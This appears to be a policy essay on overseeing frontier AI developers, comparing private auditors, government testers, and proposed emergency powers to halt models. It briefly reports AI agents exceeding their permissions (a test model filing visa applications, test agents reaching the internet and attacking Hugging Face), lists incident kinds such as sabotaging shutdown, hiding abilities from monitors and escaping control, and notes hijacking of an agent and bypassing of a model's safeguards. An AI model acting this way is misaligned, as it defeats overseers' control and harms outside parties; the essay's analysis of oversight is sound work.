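Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest credit rating agencies' business interests affected their ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency and found that the team monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than the team closer to the agency's commercial side. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business to lose.

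In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded credit rating agencies to collect fees upfront, so that they would earn something even if a bank took its business elsewhere. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services they could offer. The Senate had voted to have a public board assign agencies to complex securities, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea. Issuers still generally choose and pay their rating agency.

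In aviation, the checkers can be even closer to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. As a result, the officials who set training requirements for airline pilots did not know all the conditions in which the software could operate.

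A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do certification work and forbids managers from interfering with them. In 2024 an expert panel created by that law found that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay. An IVO's staff would be better protected than these employees because they would work for a separate organization. But if that organization depended on one developer for half its income, they could face similar pressure.

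### Comparing the FRONTIER Act's rules

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would bar a developer and its yearly compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and would forbid the developer to make payment depend on the audit's result. For IVOs, the bill leaves most of the details to the Under Secretary, who would write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of funding. A senior official at the IVO would have to certify in each report that the organization had no conflicts of interest under those rules.

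These provisions deal better with shareholdings and bribes than with the hope of repeat business. An IVO could own no shares in Northmoor, charge a flat fee and disclose all its income, and still worry that Northmoor would hire someone else next year. Other industries offer several ways to reduce that worry.

| Design choice | Experience elsewhere | FRONTIER Act's approach to IVOs |
|---|---|---|
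| Regulator assigns the auditor | Part of the package that worked in Gujarat | Developer chooses |
| Pooled, fixed fee | Part of the same package | No pool; developer hires the IVO |
| Rotation | Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports; US law rotates the lead audit partner but not the firm | No rule in the bill; the Under Secretary might add one |
| Re-inspection | Part of the Gujarat package; also used in US financial auditing | Under Secretary may order it but need not |
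| Auditor liability | Investors can sue financial auditors | Victims of a catastrophe can rarely sue |
| Ban on other business | US law bans most consulting for audit clients | Left to regulations |

Having the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers would address the problem most directly, because Northmoor could no longer reward a lenient IVO with another contract. Congress would probably have to amend the bill, which has the developer hire the IVO. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. A single three-year term might suit frontier AI, since an IVO would need months to understand a developer's models and internal systems.

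A pooled fee would fit easily into the bill, which already makes large developers pay the government's costs of registering them. The government could collect the cost of assessments the same way and pay the IVOs itself. The fee would have to be high enough to fund proper assessments. If the fund paid $300,000 for one that cost $1 million, IVOs would have to skip tests, much as Gujarat's auditors seem to have skipped measurements.

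Re-inspection is harder for AI than for pollution. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic. An inspector can still repeat the tests behind an IVO's verdict. If Northmoor's IVO reported that the company's screening was hard to get around, a second team could spend two weeks trying to get around it. If that team succeeded in an afternoon, the Under Secretary would have good reason to examine the IVO's other work.

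Inspectors cannot retest some things, such as how staff handled an alert, so they need records made at the time. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without such records and truly independent verification.

The bill should make at least some rechecks mandatory and unannounced. If an IVO knew the Under Secretary would repeat a fifth of its tests, it would have a reason to be accurate even if the developer still paid it. But Duflo and colleagues think rechecks alone would be a weak incentive while clients could still choose a lenient auditor.

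Liability is a less promising remedy. The bill protects licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, and the few victims who could sue would need clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost billions of dollars in property could not sue the IVO. Removing this protection might make IVOs more careful, but it could also discourage qualified organizations from applying, and none of them could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

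Fines for careless reports would be more useful, because the government could impose them before anyone was hurt. The bill's section on verification prohibits IVOs from knowingly misleading in their reports, but it sets fines only for developers.

### Few experts and few clients

Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, but there might be only three IVOs, with five very large developers to assess. With so few clients, an IVO could lose half its income or more when one left. If the government assigned IVOs to developers, it would remove that threat, but the same assessors would still meet the same managers repeatedly, and some would hope to work for them one day.

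A small market could have one advantage, because a well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this but observe that reporting in the United States has not been reliable without a regulator's oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

A strict ban on other business could shrink the pool further. METR and the other evaluators that OpenAI has agreed to admit are among the organizations with the most relevant experience. If the rules disqualified anyone who had recently worked with a developer, the first IVOs might have to do without them. A narrower ban would stop an IVO from doing other work for a developer while assessing it, and for a year or two before and after, but would still let it do research with other developers.

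The bill also lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who must follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. One biosecurity laboratory could serve every IVO, which would make good use of scarce experts. But if the Under Secretary asked a second IVO to recheck the first one's work, both might send the biology tests to the same laboratory, in which case the recheck would add little.

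Gujarat avoided this problem by having engineering colleges do the rechecks. The colleges knew how to measure pollution but never competed for the same audits. CAISI, the US government's model-testing body, could play a similar role if it had enough staff, because it doesn't depend on developers for fees.

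## Government testing and supervision

Government testers don't need developers' fees, so they avoid the main weakness of private auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom both test frontier models. Both rely on developers for access, and neither can block the release of a model that it thinks is dangerous.

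### How a government test works

A test begins with an agreement between the government and a developer. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to get access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The testers usually connect to a model online, so the weights stay with the company. They may ask for a version without its filters and then attack the filters separately.

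The quickest test is a fixed set of questions. CAISI and the data company Scale AI developed one called DualChem, which FedScoop describes in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has 600 chemistry questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. When models recognized a question as potentially dangerous, they usually still answered it.

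Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy. But a model's correct answer about synthesis doesn't show that a novice could use it to make a weapon. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its biology tests. Scale is also an awkward choice of partner, because Meta, itself a frontier developer, bought 49% of it in 2025.

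Attacking a product's defences takes longer and can be more useful. In 2025 CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. By combining them with a known method of hijacking AI agents, CAISI's testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. In both cases OpenAI wanted to fix the flaws and could do so with little effort.

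The Congressional Research Service points out that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so the public may never learn the results. The agreements also did not cover other frontier companies. If testers find something alarming a few days before a launch, they can warn the developer, but the developer decides whether to delay it.

### CAISI and AISI

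The two bodies have similar legal positions but very different resources.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Power to demand access | None | None |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Staff | Very small; no permanent head | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 |

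ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, therefore spends far less on testing them than the United Kingdom does.

The government hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although most of the proposals discussed below still use the old name.

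Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but the critics' worry is harder to dismiss while the center publishes nothing, because outsiders could not tell if a report had been softened.

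### The White House order on AI security

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, rather than to CAISI. The text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process has four steps:

1. National security agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking.
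2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will have early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

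Trump's AI executive order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but argues that it creates a significant system for reviewing models before release.

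These arrangements have large gaps. The classified tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The government's 30-day access period is also tied to a planned release to partners. OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the period might never have begun. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find some risks, and that the order provides no new money. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

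Outsiders can't check how well the process works. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Some secrecy is justified because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, but that doesn't explain hiding the starting date or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

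The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. I think this is a good way to find experts quickly. But the Department of Defense would choose the centers and already pays for much of their work, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

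The process may also be less voluntary than it looks. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the broader claim that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". One known suspension doesn't establish a regular practice, but if the claim is right, developers face something close to a licensing system without published rules or a clear way to appeal.

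### Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new group called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's preferred term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group coordinates federal policy and will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon research official. The group answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role.

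The force acted more like a regulator within a week. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported on 9 October, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the administration was taking a more active stance after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. A State Department official said that one of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise any department systems.

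The force responded that AI companies must report and fix such incidents as a national security obligation. Its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Companies may comply anyway, because they want government contracts and good relations with the White House. The demand does cover incidents that state laws largely miss, such as the visa applications, which hurt nobody. But it doesn't define an incident or set a deadline, so companies can't be sure what they have to report or when, and a later administration could drop the demand without changing any law.

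### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can compel a developer to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. In a serious case it would probably use its powers in this order:

1. *Request for information.* The AI Office can start with an informal dialogue. The Commission can then demand the documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.
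2. *Evaluation.* If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand technical access for these tests, including to source code.
3. *Required measures.* The Commission can tell the company to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can also tell the company to reduce that risk. A company can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
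4. *Restriction or withdrawal.* The Commission can require the company to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Suppose the AI Office doubts that Northmoor's screening for biological weapons works. It would ask for the company's own test results. If these were too limited, it could have experts try to get around the screening. If the experts succeeded easily, the Commission could require a stronger filter and, if Northmoor refused, take the model off the European market. No American agency has a comparable series of steps set out in law.

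In December 2026 these powers had been in force for only four months, and a dispute that went through all four stages would probably take longer. The AI Office already had some information to work from, because companies that signed the Code of Practice were sending it their frameworks and model reports. For models that were on the European market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

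The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release, so customers may already be using a dangerous model when an evaluation begins.

### Proposals for compulsory tests before release

OpenAI proposed compulsory government testing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on the day Trump signed his order. The best guide to it is a critical commentary of the same title by Khan (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

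Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would first build up its staff and equipment. Developers would then have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

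Khan argues that a test can't really block a release if the developer can ignore it. Publishing a bad result would embarrass the company, and victims could sue it later, but neither would stop a catastrophic release. The deadline weakens the test further, most of all when CAISI is busiest.

Suppose the deadline is six weeks, each test takes three weeks, and CAISI has enough staff to test two models at a time. CAISI can then finish only four tests before the deadline, so if Northmoor and four rivals all submit models in the same week, one of the five can go on sale untested. This could easily happen, because developers often release competing models within weeks of each other. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension. In this example, the extension would delay the fifth model by three weeks so that it could be tested before it reached customers.

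OpenAI's concern about delay is reasonable. An underfunded agency with no deadline could hold up a harmless model for months, and officials could abuse a power to block releases. A deadline with one short extension would deal with the delay. The risk of abuse depends on who can stop a model and what evidence they need. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, as in aviation regulation.

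Testers also need agreed methods. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development, yet OpenAI's plan would have CAISI assess both. CAISI would work out the methods with the developers. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise but wants it to publish the methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over their text. Otherwise, the companies could shape the definition of a dangerous model while the government took responsibility for it.

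A test before release would also miss risks that arise earlier, during training and internal use. OpenAI partly addresses this by proposing that private bodies certified by CAISI periodically assess powerful models used inside companies. Those assessments would bring back the problem of who chooses and pays the assessor. Khan thinks the government could do the work itself because there are only about five frontier developers, and that this might be quicker than creating a new private industry and easier to keep independent.

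### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

ARI has the most detailed plan for government assessment. It would cover any developer that trains a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The plan has no revenue test, so it would cover even the version of Northmoor that sells nothing.

Government staff would test models and examine how the company works. Tests can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the company responding. Staff examining the company can also find that it never ran the tests it promised. Licensed private verifiers could join later if enough good ones appeared, but the government would always do some of the work and always judge for itself whether a framework was adequate.

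ARI models its examination team on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest American banks. Nuclear regulation offers another precedent. A federal rule requires nuclear plants to give resident inspectors immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which resembles the "employee-like access" that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to private evaluators.

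| | Nuclear resident inspectors | Examiners at the largest US banks |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Usually at least two, based at the plant | A dedicated team for each bank |
| Access | Any area, subject to safety and security rules; staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming | Books, records and staff across the bank |
| Powers | Report violations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine a plant or order it to shut down | Issue confidential findings that the bank must address; their agencies can impose fines and restrictions |
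| Who pays | Mostly the plants, through fees to the government | The banks, through fees to the regulators |
| Protection against capture | Inspectors normally move on after a few years | Rotation and limits on taking jobs at the bank |

Under both systems, the company pays but can't choose its inspector or end the arrangement. METR has similar day-to-day access at Anthropic, but it isn't backed by a government agency that can order a repair.

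Even close supervision has failed. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. There had been warning signs for years, and government inspectors had been based at the plant throughout. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also let the owner postpone a safety inspection by several weeks. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced that decision.

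Examiners had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it collapsed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems quickly. The warnings were confidential, so depositors and investors couldn't act on them.

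Both regulators had access, but the inspectors at Davis-Besse did not recognize what the signs meant, and the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank did not follow up firmly. A resident examiner at OpenAI could have made either mistake on 27 June 2026. The examiner might have seen the monitoring alert and agreed with the staff on call that the test need not stop, or might have disagreed but spent the two weeks before the attack began drafting a formal finding.

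Examiners would need clear rules for what happens after a warning. For example, if an agent reached the internet without permission, the rules could require a report to a senior official the same day and suspension of the test until that official replied. Nuclear and bank regulators developed most of their rules over decades. AI examiners would start with far fewer, so ARI is right to pair them with minimum federal standards.

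### Can governments hire enough experts?

A fairly small team would be enough. Ten resident examiners at each of five developers would total 50 people. If each cost $600,000 a year in pay, equipment and support, the team would cost $30 million a year. That is three times CAISI's budget but less than 1% of the average yearly AI spending that would put a single company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. According to Khan, a draft House bill implies roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. That would pay for the team and leave money for testing.

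Running tests takes much less computing power than training a model, so Khan expects the main costs to be experts' salaries and secure facilities for classified work. OpenAI suggests copying the special hiring rules the government used for its semiconductor programme. Khan replies that those rules make hiring faster but don't close the pay gap with AI companies. ARI suggests using the pay rules of a national laboratory. AISI has shown that a government can attract people from leading AI companies by paying well above normal civil service rates, though its staff also get early access to new models and can publish some of their research.

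Most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a frontier developer, and many will want to do so again. Khan thinks this makes a revolving door almost unavoidable and calls for rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff return to industry. A long waiting period would put off some good applicants. A ban of about a year on joining a company that the person had examined would be easier to accept, since they could still join other developers.

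I think the United States could hire enough experts to supervise five developers, though probably not enough to repeat every test on every version of every model. Recruiting them would be harder than funding them, because few skilled researchers will leave a well-paid job for an agency that fired one director within days, lost the next within months and no longer publishes its work.

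## Powers to halt or restrict a model

A government inspector who finds a dangerous model can do little unless someone has the authority to stop it. Congress had passed no law for that purpose by the end of 2026, so when the Trump administration wanted to restrict two models that June, it used export rules.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model, even inside the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick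 signed the letter.

Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and covered some of Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Commerce did not order Anthropic to cut off everyone, but the company switched off both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

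Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of its product reaching foreign military intelligence. Commerce had regularly sent these notices, known as "is-informed" letters, to restrict exports of chips to China, according to Just Security.

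Using export controls to restrict access to an AI model over the internet was new. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code, so it is "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic has released the technology to that user. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

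The facts were also in dispute. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic responded that every other model it tested, including several weaker ones, could write the same code. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken seriously enough the government's request to fix the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

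On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

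The government therefore got a repair and several concessions within 18 days. But Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger, and the company did not know what would end the suspension. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for lifting the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, later sponsored bills that would give the government explicit power to stop a model.

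### Four ways to design the power

Obernolte's bill is the FRONTIER Act, and Lieu's is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarizes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Other politicians want developers to get permission before they build or release a model.

| Design | Who decides | On what finding | For how long | How a developer can object |
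|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Hearing at the department, then a federal court in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | No limit | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court in Washington |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe | No limit in Baker Botts' summary | Government must persuade the judge first |
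| Prior permission | Licensing agency | Developer has met the agency's standard | Until the agency agrees | Depends on the law |

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of all four because it began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent to wait, the Secretary could skip the notice but would have to explain why in writing.

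Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Northmoor on 1 March. The company has ten days to request a hearing and does so on 3 March. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 2 April. Northmoor is entitled to see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. If the Secretary decides on the last possible day, the order lapses on 9 April unless a final order replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

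The hearing has limited independence because the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the decision. Before a final order, Northmoor can bring only constitutional claims in court. Afterward, it can ask the federal district court in Washington to set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful. The judge would not decide afresh whether the model was dangerous, and the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

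An order as short as the Fable 5 controls, which lasted 18 days, might end before any court could review the evidence behind it. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review provisional orders within a week. In other respects, Anthropic would have been better off under the bill than it was in June. The order would have had to describe the source of the danger, any repair that would remove it and the conditions for lifting the order. Congress would have received a copy within three days.

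The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another Fable 5 letter, because in June Commerce gave a different reason, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the bill's limits did not apply. Extending the rule to any order that cuts off access to a model over the internet would close most of this gap.

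The bill covers the activities relevant to an attack like the one in July, since an order can stop internal use and can be as narrow as suspending one kind of test. But the Secretary could not have made the required finding from the 27 June alert, because it did not indicate an imminent catastrophe.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or shut down their most powerful systems. Homeland Security could order a company to do so, but could not do it directly. It could then inspect the company's premises and records to check that it had complied. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

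The bill encourages measures short of a shutdown. A company could limit how fast a model runs, disable one capability, or move customers to an earlier version. Businesses and public services may depend on the model, so shutting it down without warning could itself cause harm.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text that Lieu's office published is narrower, because Homeland Security must first determine that an incident has occurred. The following would count:

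1. A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. A system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. A system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A system escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

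Requiring an incident has some advantages. Officials can more easily prove that something happened than that a catastrophe is coming, and three of the four kinds of incident can occur before anyone is hurt. But the fourth kind is very broad, and might include an AI sales assistant offering unauthorized discounts. The Secretary's response would still have to be proportionate.

None of the four covers behaviour during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to outsiders. OpenAI's prototype is excluded on both counts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, was already on sale but was running in the same test. Fox News concludes that the attack would probably not have triggered the power. OpenAI would have a strong case, although the government could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they had reached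 another company's servers.

There is a good reason to exclude tests. Researchers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a developer might look less hard for it if finding it risked a shutdown. But Congress could protect that research by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Congress would also need to cover models that a company uses only internally.

The bill's timing is odd for an emergency power. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. Once Homeland Security issued an order, the company would have only 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the order would stand. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would not expire, so the company would have to persuade the Secretary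 or the court to end it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a broader objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough against a break-in, and that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The first point is persuasive for the July attack, which lasted three days and came to light only afterwards. The second is weaker, because the bill doesn't stop companies from doing more, and some developers have no tested shutdown procedure that the public knows about.

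Even a working shutdown mechanism would not have been enough in July. OpenAI could have stopped its test on 27 June, but its staff decided that it didn't need to.

Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Asking a judge first

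Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if a judge agreed. Baker Botts reports that the danger would have to meet the usual threshold for a catastrophic risk and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring the case, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

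Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, because it lost access to its two newest models on 90 minutes' notice. But two days earlier, it had proposed letting the government block unsafe deployments, and in its statement on 12 June it still supported such a power, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A judge would help make the process fairer, and would have made Lutnick explain in June why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the weaker models that could do the same thing.

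Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and in urgent cases without hearing the other side, so going to court need not be slow. Evidence is the greater difficulty, because the developer holds most of it. A judge with no technical staff would have to weigh the government's fears against the company's test results, and might reasonably side with the company because it knew more. Independent technical advisers, or a report from an outside evaluator with access to the model, would reduce the company's advantage.

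American surveillance law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model at once, but would require a judge's approval within a week. The government could then act as fast as under the FRONTIER Act, and a developer would not have to wait a month or more for an independent decision on a mistaken order.

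Even if the draft's rules on a model's "use" cover internal tests, the alert on 27 June would have been too weak to persuade a judge, just as it would have been too weak for an order under the FRONTIER Act.

### How much proof should "imminent" require?

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but the catastrophe itself could be years away. If a tester gets around Northmoor's screening for biological weapons in an afternoon, the model presents a risk today, even if no terrorist has tried to use it. On a stricter reading, the Secretary would need signs that a terrorist was about to try. The choice between these readings would probably decide most cases, and the bill leaves it to the Secretary and the courts.

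If the law required strong proof, most orders would come too late. Suppose shutting down Northmoor's model costs the company and its customers $40 million a day, or $1 billion over 25 days, and an AI-assisted epidemic would cost $1 trillion. A 25-day shutdown is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of an epidemic by more than 1 in 1,000. If the Secretary had to show that an epidemic was more likely than not, the Secretary could almost never issue a worthwhile order.

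A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would be too low. Nearly every order issued at that level would turn out to have been unnecessary, and an official could claim so small a risk for almost any capable model. Anthropic similarly warned in June that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness in its safeguards, new releases would stop across the industry. Unnecessary orders can also make people less safe, because many defenders use such models to find flaws before attackers do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

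The proof required should therefore depend on what the order does. If Northmoor could switch off only its model's answers on dangerous biology, at $1 million a day, doing so for 25 days would cost $25 million, which would be worth spending to reduce the risk by 1 in 40,000. A three-day pause in a single internal test would often cost even less, and an unexplained connection to the internet should be enough to justify it. Under such a rule, an official who learned of the alert on 27 June could have stopped OpenAI's test without having to predict a catastrophe.

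Agreed technical measures of severity would also help. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. The score depends on how much the method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. The government should test the scale before relying on it, since the companies drafting it would benefit from low scores.

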